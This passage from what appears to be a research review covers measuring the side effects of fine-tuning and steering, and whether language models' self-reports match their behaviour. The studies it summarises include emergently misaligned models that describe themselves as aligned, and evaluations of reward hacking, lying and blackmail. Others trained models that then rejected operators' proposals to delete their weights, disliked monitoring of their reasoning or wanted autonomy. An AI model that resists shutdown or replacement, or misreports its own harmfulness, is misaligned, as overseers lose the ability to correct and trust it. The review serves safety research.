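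Alderete and colleagues then used separate data to search for each method's best learning rate, and repeated the test. LoRA's original rate had been too high. At the new rates LoRA led by 0.37 points (interval 0.00 to 0.75), so the methods were equivalent even at a margin of 1 point. They present this as a supplement to the planned test, not a replacement. An apparent difference between two methods may therefore only mean that one was better tuned.

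When the comparison is between averages over m training runs per method, the minimum detectable effect is about

2.8 · σ · √(2/m)

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. In their pilot runs σ was 1.7 points, so 15 runs per method could detect a difference of 1.7 points, while three runs could detect only 3.9. If an observed difference was smaller than its minimum detectable effect, they reported only an upper limit on its size.

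### What accuracy and flips miss

A benchmark that doesn't require written answers can miss large side effects. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three models on new facts from two subject areas. On MMLU, which they scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options, the average loss was 0.4 points. On four benchmarks that require a written answer, the average loss was 35 points. The typical reply to an instruction-following prompt shrank from 190 words to 20, and on a reasoning benchmark the share of answers that the scoring program could not read rose from 6% to 45%.

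Counting flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, reveals changes that cancel out in average accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed using flips to measure the distance between two models rather than their capability. In *CorrSteer* (2025), a steering method and fine-tuning reached comparable accuracy on MMLU, but steering changed 879 answers and fine-tuning changed 2,724. Flips do not include a switch from one wrong answer to another, or a right answer that has become curt or rude.

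Some flips also happen when nobody has changed the model. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 questions with identical settings, and 1.3% of the scores flipped. Different hardware or serving software (the program that runs the model) raised this to as much as 2.8%, because small rounding errors add up. The number of flips also doesn't measure how much damage there is. Kübler and colleagues tested two versions of the model that store some of its numbers less precisely, with flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%. One showed no loss of accuracy, while the other lost 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain.

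Testing on many benchmarks makes false alarms more likely. If the model hasn't changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level still have a 64% chance of producing at least one. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Pooling all the questions into one test avoids this problem and is the best way to detect a general decline, but it can hide a large loss on one small benchmark. Kübler and colleagues therefore add a separate test for the largest drop on any single benchmark.

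### KL divergence on unrelated prompts

KL divergence can detect a shift in probabilities before any answer changes, but its size is hard to interpret. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured how often the most probable next token changed in 802 compressed or deliberately perturbed copies of 19 open models. For a given model and set of texts, the share of changed tokens grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, but the multiplier ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. An average KL divergence of 0.01 can therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of next-token choices changed.

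Felicio recommends reporting total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and "no" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the total variation is 0.3. Across the 802 copies, the median ratio of the share of changed tokens to the average total variation was 1.05, so total variation closely approximates the share of tokens that change. The ratio was lower on code for two of three models added later. Felicio studied compression and random noise, and the approximation may not hold for fine-tuning, which can concentrate its changes in a few kinds of prompt.

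The result depends on the prompts, whatever formula is used. When Shi and colleagues trained models with a KL penalty on the answers about new facts, instruction-following accuracy still fell by 43 points. When they applied the penalty to the original model's own replies to general instructions, accuracy fell by about 3 points. The unrelated prompts should also include some that are close to the target but outside it. For a change to a model's stated identity, these would be questions about other companies' models, which Tülu 3 got wrong.

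### Long agentic tasks

Small losses compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task 61% of the time, if its errors are independent and it cannot recover from them. If its accuracy per step falls by 1 point to 98%, a drop too small to distinguish from zero with 1,000 questions, it completes the task only 36% of the time.

Real agents can recover from their mistakes or be misled by them. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to separate ordinary compounding from the effects of a long history. The evaluator measures the success rate on each stage from a clean starting point, multiplies the rates to predict success on the whole task, and compares that prediction with the result of a full run. An agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If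 it manages only 10%, something besides compounding is lowering its success rate. They cite a benchmark of linked software bugs where agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each began from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier edits. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) likewise found that errors in a model's history lead to more errors later, even in larger models.

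A developer can look for side effects by making this comparison for both the original and the changed model. If the stage scores match but the changed model falls further short of its predicted performance, it may have become worse at recovering from errors, which tests of single steps would miss. This is a realistic possibility because *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes the gains from agent training mainly to error recovery and sustained execution, not to better single steps.

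Long tasks are expensive to run, so most developers can afford to detect only large effects this way. If 20 out of 100 tasks change outcome, the standard error is about 4.5 points and the minimum detectable effect is about 12.5 points.

### Tests of disposition

Questions about disposition have no answer key, so evaluators usually have another model classify the replies. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, on whether a model would seek more resources or autonomy than its task needs. Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and compared each version with one trained only on correct answers.

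When three quarters of the answers were harmful and Qwen reasoned step by step before replying, the share of acceptable replies fell by 1.2 points, with an interval from a fall of 3.2 to a rise of 1.4. By most standards, the model would pass in that setting. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave acceptable replies 30 points less often. A developer who tests only with reasoning on, the default, can miss nearly all of the change, and a customer who turns reasoning off to save money will then encounter it.

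An overall score can also hide changes in its parts. In a preliminary run over seven dispositions, Kaplan's total did not change, although two dispositions shifted clearly. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) averages eleven measures into one score and counts improvements as negative damage, so a gain on one measure can cancel a loss on another.

Small sets of questions can also miss side effects. With Kaplan's 35 harmful requests, only changes of 11 to 23 points could be reliably detected, so "refusals did not change" means very little at that size. The prompts must also give the behaviour a chance to appear. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* addresses this by measuring 67 behaviours over a pooled set of contexts. Even then, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

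### Controls

After finding an off-target change, a developer can find out whether the model caused it by testing the original and modified models with identical prompts and serving software. In *Pioneer Agent* (2026), accuracy in one run dropped to 11% because the evaluation left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model needed. Faulty chat templates, the markup that wraps each message, have caused problems in work on refusals. Kaplan's readings of an unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers. A simple check is to test the original model twice, since any difference between the results is noise.

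Training with several seeds shows whether another run would have the same effect. Three of the 15 LoRA models in Alderete and colleagues' planned test scored between 77.7% and 80.7%, well below the average of 82.6%. Someone who had trained only one of those three would have greatly overstated LoRA's disadvantage. Testing that model on more questions would have measured its score more precisely, but wouldn't have shown that the run was unusually poor.

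Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on the same amount of unrelated data shows whether any training would have had the same effect. Kaplan's model trained on correct medical advice refused 79% of harmful requests, compared with 87% before training. The drop was within the noise, but someone who compared a model trained on harmful advice only with the original model would have attributed all of that drop to the harmful advice.

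Shuffling the labels keeps the same prompts and answers but breaks the link between them, which tests whether the model learned from that link or only from the format. Researchers have used this control when training models to state their confidence. Alderete and colleagues ran a related control after finding that accuracy rose from 78.7% to 82.7% when a model learned to write a reason after its verdict. Accuracy was 80.3% with reasons taken from other prompts and 78.2% with one fixed sentence of similar length. This suggests that the extra length did not help and that much of the gain depended on the reason matching the prompt.

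Reversing the reward shows whether the direction of training matters, and researchers have tried this on self-descriptions. If a model's code gets equally worse whether training rewards high or low confidence, the damage comes from the training process rather than the level of confidence it taught.

Steering with a random direction of the same length shows how much disturbance any push of that size would cause. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, random directions produced 54% to 60% as much KL divergence as the chosen direction. More than half of the disturbance therefore had little to do with the behaviour the researchers were steering.

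### Comparing methods at the same target effect

A method can look selective because it does very little. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors and measured the average change on four general benchmarks. Their method, FINCH, takes smaller steps on batches of examples that the model currently predicts badly.

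| Method | Accuracy on new facts (%) | Average change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5 | 0.0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| Standard, small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 |

Fine-tuning with a small learning rate lost only 1.5 points outside the target, but it gained 12 points on the new facts instead of 30. Its small loss is therefore weak evidence of how much it would lose if it learned as much as the others. Standard fine-tuning and FINCH reached almost the same accuracy on the target, so their changes outside it (−9.6 and +0.1 points, respectively) can be compared fairly. FINCH's advantage was smaller but still clear on Llama-3-8B, where it lost 1.2 points and standard fine-tuning lost 9.0.

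Dividing the target effect by the side effects can give weak methods high scores. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports such a ratio, and one steering method scored above 7 for reducing bias in two models despite having little effect on bias. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) subtracts side effects from the target effect instead, which works only if both are on the same scale.

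Another flaw of ratios that use KL divergence, such as KL divided by effect in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), is that they change with steering strength even when the method is the same. For small changes, the target effect grows roughly in proportion to the strength, while KL divergence grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly doubles the ratio. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, doubling the strength raised the divergence from 0.019 to 0.076, and doubling it again raised it to 0.303.

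It is better to run every method at several strengths, which for fine-tuning means varying the learning rate or the number of steps. The developer then plots off-target effects against the target effect and compares the curves at the same target effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about interventions inside a network, where a target score at one strength does not settle the trade-off between target and off-target effects. Developers can also hold the off-target effect fixed and compare target effects. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) does this by setting a limit on KL divergence on neutral sentences and comparing how much steering each direction achieves within it. If two methods never reach the same target effect, they cannot be compared fairly by matching it.

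### A short protocol

1. Before training, write down the target effect, the behaviours that should stay the same, and a margin for each, based on the loss that a user would notice.
2. Test the original model twice with identical prompts, software and hardware. Treat the difference as the noise floor.
3. Estimate from a pilot how many answers will flip, and calculate the minimum detectable effect. If it is larger than the margin, add questions or ask each one several times.
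4. Train or edit the model at several strengths and with several seeds. Train a control on unrelated data of equal size, and add shuffled labels, reversed rewards or random directions where they fit the method.
5. Test written answers, some long tasks, and disposition in every reasoning mode that customers can select. Measure KL divergence or total variation on prompts both close to the target and far from it.
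6. Compare methods only where their target effects match.
7. Report n, b, c and the 90% interval for each measure with right and wrong answers, and an interval for every other measure. Write "equivalent" if the interval lies inside the margin, "not equivalent" if it lies wholly outside, and "inconclusive" if it straddles the edge. Keep the result for every item, so that others can repeat the paired tests.

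## How well self-reports match behaviour before any change

A developer who plans to change what a model says about itself needs to know whether those statements are linked to its behaviour. If the link is weak, the developer may be able to change the statements without changing the behaviour. But a weak link also makes self-reports less useful, because an auditor learns little by asking a model about itself. Researchers have tested the link by questioning existing models and comparing their answers with their behaviour.

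### Personality questionnaires

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave language models two questionnaires that psychologists use on people. One measures the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other measures self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals.

The paper first compares six base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions later trained as assistants. The assistants described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less between runs on five of the six traits. The paper reports that openness rose by about 1.5 standard deviations, but that number appears to be a coefficient from a regression predicting which models were assistants, so only the direction of the change is reliable.

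Twelve assistant models then took behavioural tests: a card game that measures risk-taking, a word-association test of social bias, factual questions that call for a confidence rating, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagrees with the model. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a test result were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people predicts, close to the 50% expected by chance.

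The 52% shows that the links do not follow the human pattern, but a self-report can still be related to behaviour in the opposite direction. If the tests were independent, about 5% of them would be significant by chance, so 24% suggests that some self-reports do go with behaviour. However, the human findings do not reliably predict the direction of these links. Only Qwen3-235B matched the human pattern clearly more often than chance would predict (82%).

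Han and colleagues also instructed the models to play an agreeable character, using three styles of prompt. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply with all three, but the models' tendency to give in to a user's opinion changed little and inconsistently. Instructing the models to play a character with strong self-regulation also changed their questionnaire answers but did not significantly change their risk-taking. A prompt can therefore change a self-description much more than the matching behaviour, although the study used only one behavioural test for each character.

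### Questions about one particular behaviour

Broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.2. The same group took up this objection in a second study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). It used questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts an act from a person's intention to do that particular thing. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The model reports, for example, whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it is cautious in general, as in a Big Five item.

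The study tested 11 models, each under 54 combinations of settings such as the system prompt and the amount of randomness. The correlations below show whether the settings that made a model state a stronger intention or attitude also made it behave accordingly. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour after the questionnaire matched its behaviour in a fresh conversation.

| Task | Report and task in one conversation | In separate conversations | Stability of the behaviour |
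|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the link between self-reports and behaviour averaged +0.40 across the first three tasks, close to the human figure. The best Big Five traits reached no more than +0.07 on the same tasks, so the objection was partly right. But when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall.

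On the task that measures giving in to users, the models' self-reports were fairly stable between the two arrangements (+0.59), but their behaviour was not. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour, because a model that has just evaluated a policy tends to adopt it. A test that puts the questionnaire and the task in one conversation therefore partly measures the questionnaire's effect on behaviour.

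The bias result is stable, but a model made more stereotyped associations under the settings where it reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Those self-reports would mislead an auditor who believed them, though they could be useful to one who knew about the reversal. The most encouraging result for self-reports is on honesty about confidence, but the researchers call it provisional, and the design did not allow one of the checks they ran on the other tasks.

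Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more stable in three quarters of the model-task combinations. It did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it.

### Predictions that can be checked

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would do something and compared the predictions with measured rates. Their nine evaluations cover demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, factual knowledge, abandoning correct answers, exploiting a flawed scoring scheme, breaking an airline's rules as a customer service agent, handing customers over to a human, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each frontier model with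 and without step-by-step reasoning and counted these as separate entries, making twelve in total.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of abandoned answers, the conditions are academic subjects, and the measured rate is how often the model drops a correct answer when a user insists it is wrong. The model predicts its rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. Llama 3.3 70B scored zero because it predicted the same rate, 0%, for every subject.

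A model could also score well just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar therefore repeated the questions, replacing "you" with "capable AI agents in general", and added other controls. The table shows average correlations.

| Information available | Model asked about itself | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16, asked about AI agents in general |
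| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28, another model given the same record |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28, asked about AI agents in general |
| Measured behaviour of other models | not asked | +0.53, average of the other models' rates |

The controls suggest that the rise from +0.04 to +0.24 with better information reflects little self-knowledge. When models answered the same question about AI agents in general, their answers matched behaviour at least as well as their answers about themselves. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.10 to +0.03, so any advantage from asking a model about itself is probably tiny. Each model's answers also matched the other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn from text how AI assistants behave and repeat that when asked about themselves.

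The one clear effect of the word "you" was on evaluations where a high rate is harmful. On these, models that had only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

After accounting for the average behaviour of other models, predictions based on the exact questions still had a correlation of +0.12 with the remaining variation in behaviour, so the study does not show that models know nothing about themselves. On factual knowledge, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, because models find the same subjects hard, so a poor result there means little. On the airline tests, nearly all of the reliable variation was specific to a model, but these tests had only seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of each long interaction.

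Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a real improvement is still possible. The main score measures only whether a model's self-reports predict *where* it will misbehave more often. A model could fail at this and still correctly report that it is more compliant than its competitors.

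### Training a model on its own record

If models lack knowledge of their own behaviour, a developer could try to supply it. Blandfort and Pawar used LoRA to fine-tune four models on records of their own behaviour. A training prompt showed several yes-or-no questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer "yes". The correct reply was the model's measured rate.

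They tested the result on 40 held-out categories of question. The quantity to predict was a model's bias towards "yes", meaning how much more often it endorses a behaviour when endorsing it requires answering "yes" rather than "no". They measured this bias again after training.

| Model | Correlation before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Shift in the bias |
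|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting. Llama's bias shifted by 27 percentage points. The training replies were only numbers describing the model's answers, so this is direct evidence that training on self-reports can change behaviour, at least when the reports are as closely related to the behaviour as they were here.

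Because training can shift the behaviour, a developer has to measure it again afterwards. Scoring the trained Qwen model against its old record would have overrated its self-knowledge, at 0.95 instead of 0.85. Scoring the trained Llama that way would have underrated it. Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but by their figures its predictions fit its new behaviour much better than its old behaviour. A second round of training on the new record could shift the behaviour again, so the developer is looking for a fixed point, which is a model whose behaviour doesn't change when it learns to describe it.

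On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour was 0.22 higher when re-measured after training, but only about 0.09 of that gain was specific to Llama. Training had also made Llama more typical, so a forecast based only on other models' behaviour improved by 0.13.

In a separate experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to predict features of its answer to a single prompt, such as the second word. Its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the improvement barely carried over to its self-reports on the behavioural evaluations, where the average correlation rose from +0.18 to +0.19.

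### When behaviour changes first

In other studies, models' self-reports do seem to match their behaviour. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to behave in a certain way but not to describe that behaviour, and the models could still describe it when asked. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the experiments. They trained models to prefer risky gambles, write insecure code, or steer a user into saying a secret word, then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" With a full set of adapters, all the answers about risk matched the trained behaviour, as did 82% of the answers about code.

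<!-- Editor: S7 is left unused, because the tool had ruled that paper out and the researcher's question about this copy is still open. "Tell Me About Yourself" is told here from S2, S3 and S8. -->

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, applied the idea to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then reversed the change by training the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the worst of ten replies to each of 320 provocative prompts. They also asked the models to rate themselves in four ways. One of these was indirect and asked the model to reply in one language if it was harmless and in another if it was harmful.

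On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the trivia models' replies rose from near zero to 0.71, then fell to 0.43 after the corrective training. Their self-rated harmfulness reached 0.62, then fell to 0.14. Across all 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. Much of this correlation comes from the contrast between unmodified models and models that had just had harmful training, so it does not show that self-ratings track small differences in harmfulness.

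The self-ratings matched behaviour less well after the corrective stage. The largest trivia model recovered almost completely, with harmfulness falling from 0.80 to 0.18. The two smaller trivia models still averaged about 0.55, but their self-ratings had dropped, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have concluded that the repair had worked.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a sharper split. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model which of two AI systems it resembled, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned. The table also shows the share of test questions that drew at least one harmful answer in ten attempts.

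| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The models trained on security and legal advice were as harmful as any, yet they always identified with the aligned system. When shown one of its own very harmful answers beside a harmless alternative, the insecure-code model also picked its own answer as the more likely one only 14% of the time, compared with 99% for the financial model. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, but less clearly. The three models that chose the aligned description still gave numerical self-ratings that partly reflected their misalignment, at 0.28 to 0.41 compared with 0.04 for the original model.

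### Self-knowledge or a learned self-description

A model might describe its trained behaviour correctly because it has some access to its own tendencies, or because it learned a description along with the behaviour. On the character hypothesis, a model that has inferred a malicious character from bad medical advice would call itself malicious without examining its own tendencies. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. They still argue that agreement across several question formats, and the fall in self-ratings after corrective training, point to a consistent internal representation, but a model that had learned a character would have one too.

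Bozoukov and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on one MLP matrix in a single layer produced as many accurate self-reports about risk and code as adapters throughout the network. Adding one fixed vector to the activations worked about as well. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost perpendicular, and neither had much effect on self-reports in the other subject. A general ability to inspect one's own behaviour would more plausibly use something common to both. A vector that makes risk-related words and choices more probable would be enough to make the model take a risky gamble and answer "risk" when asked about its preferences.

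The character explanation does not easily account for the models that denied being harmful, because a malicious character should describe itself the same way whether it learned from medical or legal advice. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the internal directions for harmful behaviour and self-description were nearly perpendicular. However, they found this in every model, including those whose behaviour and self-reports had changed together, so the result shows that the two can change separately but does not explain why they did so in only half the cases.

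These studies conflict less with *Strangers to Themselves* than they seem to. Always taking the risky option is one strong tendency that a single word can describe. Blandfort and Pawar asked how a model's behaviour differs across dozens of situations, which is much harder to report because no single trait or character explains those differences. The evidence so far favours the view that models learn self-descriptions that are sometimes accurate, and there is little sign that they have a general ability to observe themselves.

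### What a correlation cannot show about an edit

Suppose that training gives a model a tendency of strength d, and that the model's self-report r and behaviour b both depend on it:

r = p · d  and  b = q · d

Across models with different values of d, the report and the behaviour correlate perfectly. An edit that changes only p alters the report but not the behaviour, while an edit that changes d alters both. The correlation is the same in either case, so a developer cannot use it to predict which kind of edit a training run will make. Kocielnik and colleagues likewise treat the links that persist across separate conversations as signs of a common origin in training, without implying that the report causes the behaviour.

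A near-zero correlation between self-reports and behaviour does not guarantee that changing one will leave the other alone, either. When the questionnaire and the behavioural test were in separate conversations, self-reports about giving in to users were unrelated to the behaviour, yet putting the questionnaire into the same conversation changed what the models did. In Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning experiment, the original correlation did not predict how far the behaviour would move. Gemma and Qwen both started at +0.76, and their behaviour shifted by 0.05 and 0.12, while Llama started at +0.46 and shifted by 0.27. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they are enough to show that a developer cannot predict an edit's side effects from the original correlation.

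Only an experiment that changes a model's self-reports and then measures its behaviour can show whether one affects the other. In one such experiment, Tagade and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on the self-reports of misaligned models can make it misaligned too.

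## Training models to describe themselves differently

Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own yes-or-no answers, then measured the same kind of answer. But training a model to talk about feelings, or to say that it is its weights, has no obvious bearing on its arithmetic or manners. Three studies from 2026 made changes of this kind and then looked for effects on other behavior and abilities. Only one ran a broad set of capability tests, and the other two mostly examined disposition.

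### Rewarding talk of feelings

Developers usually train assistants to deny having feelings. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, trained five small open models to express feelings. They wrote 100 questions in ten categories, such as self-preservation and fear of death, and kept one question from each category for testing. A typical question is "Do you want to continue existing?"

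The researchers trained rank-16 LoRA adapters with reinforcement learning. The model wrote four answers to each question. The original model, with the adapter switched off, scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it suggested that the speaker had inner experience. The algorithm then made the higher-scoring answers more probable.

The researchers also ran the procedure with the sign of the reward reversed, which pushed each model away from such talk. They used five random seeds for each model and direction, 50 runs in all, and paired each forward run with a reverse run that started from the same random adapter. The training worked in both directions. When asked whether the end of its existence made it anxious, one forward-trained Qwen3-4B said that it felt "a sense of anxiety", while its reverse-trained counterpart replied that as an AI it had no emotions. The forward-trained models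 still said that they were AIs when asked whether they were human.

The table shows the forward-trained score minus the reverse-trained score, averaged over the five seeds. The figures are in percentage points, except for emotional intelligence, which has its own scale.

| Test | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −1.7 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
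| Reasoning (BigBench Hard) | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Long texts (RULER) | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Planning, yes or no (ACPBench) | +0.3 | −0.8 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Planning, multiple choice (ACPBench) | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Bias, ambiguous questions (BBQ) | −1.6 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −3.6 | −0.9 |
| Bias, clear questions (BBQ) | +1.5 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
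| Emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench) | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −1.8 | +1.3 |
| Reading, some questions unanswerable (SQuAD2.0) | −1.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Detecting hate speech (ToxiGen) | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | −1.9 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Gives a definite answer (SycophancyEval) | +1.7 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +2.0 |
| Gives the correct answer (SycophancyEval) | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.6 |
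| Changes its answer when challenged (SycophancyEval) | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +1.6 | +2.9 |

Most of the differences are small. The clearest loss is on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores fell in all five models, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. Each drop was more than four times the standard deviation between seeds, so random variation in training does not explain it.

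Accuracy on ambiguous bias questions also fell in every model. These questions describe two people without enough information to tell which of them did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Gemma lost 3.6 points, about 15% of its twin's score. When the text did contain the answer, accuracy rose slightly. The forward-trained models also gave a definite answer more often in the trivia test, where a user sometimes offers an opinion first. A single change, a greater readiness to commit to an answer, could explain all three results. Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that the models fill gaps with imagination, as people do.

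The paper counts it as an improvement when a model changes more of its answers after a user says "I don't think that's right." This is doubtful, because the model may be abandoning correct answers. Llama changed 45.0% of its answers after forward training and 42.1% after reverse training.

Some of these tests could hardly have detected damage. All the models scored 43% or 44% on hate speech, and two of them had exactly the same average score in both directions, with no variation between seeds. This suggests that they gave nearly the same answer to every item. On ambiguous bias questions, the models scored between 10% and 24%, less than they would get by guessing among three options. None of the tests involved programming or long agentic tasks.

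### Damage that the comparison cannot show

Ishikawa and colleagues compared forward-trained with reverse-trained models for a reason. They had found that further training generally lowered a model's scores, whatever the training was about, and they wanted to isolate the effect of its content. Let o be the original model's score, c the loss that any such training causes, and e the effect of teaching the model to express feelings. If reverse training has the opposite effect, then

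forward = o − c + e

reverse = o − c − e

forward − reverse = 2e

The shared loss c cancels out when the two models' scores are subtracted, so Qwen3-0.6B's difference of −1.9 points on TruthfulQA could mean that the forward-trained model lost 1.9 points and its twin lost none, or that they lost 11.9 and 10 points respectively. It could also mean that training a model to sound like a machine made it more truthful.

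A developer needs to know −c + e, the change from the original model. Readers cannot calculate this change because the paper's appendix lists average scores for both trained versions but none for the original models. Judging by the variation between seeds, four of the five models would pass an equivalence test on instruction following with a margin of 2 points. But passing would only show that the two trained versions score within 2 points of each other.

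The design also assumes that c is the same in both directions. The researchers tried to be strict about this by choosing checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) where the forward-trained model had moved further from the original than the reverse-trained one, as measured by KL divergence on the test questions. They could not do this for Qwen3-0.6B, because its reverse-trained version had always moved further. That should have favoured the forward-trained version, but the forward-trained version did worse on instruction following and reading, so the content of the training probably did matter for this smallest model.

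The study also did not measure the models' dispositions outside these benchmarks. Ishikawa and colleagues summarise earlier work in which James Chua and colleagues trained models to claim to be conscious. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a wish for autonomy and lasting memory, although the training text contained none of these views. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models. The models remained cooperative on practical tasks.

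### Telling a model what "I" refers to

Hao and Ho changed what "I" refers to when a model uses the word, which is more basic than whether the model claims to have feelings. They wrote five definitions: the model's weights, the process now running, its family of past and future versions, its goal, or its preferences. Each definition specifies what counts as the same individual and when that individual ends. For example, a model defined as its weights ends when "that tensor no longer exists anywhere".

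For each definition, Hao and Ho produced 1,200 short dialogues that pair a question about identity with an answer. They used a separate model to check that none expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement. The dialogues therefore included when a model would end, but nothing to suggest that it should mind. Hao and Ho trained five open models on each definition, which gave 25 trained versions.

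In the main test, an operator proposes to end one of the five things, says that the replacement would meet the team's requirements equally well, and asks the model to approve or decline. The paper reports that models trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 points more often than the original models did. The increase was 52 points for models trained to identify with the process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for the preferences.

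Averaging the results for the five individual models in the paper's appendix gives the rejection rates below, which do not match the figures above.

| What the operator proposes to end | Original models (%) | Models trained to identify with it (%) | Models trained on the other four definitions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53 | 71 | 24 |
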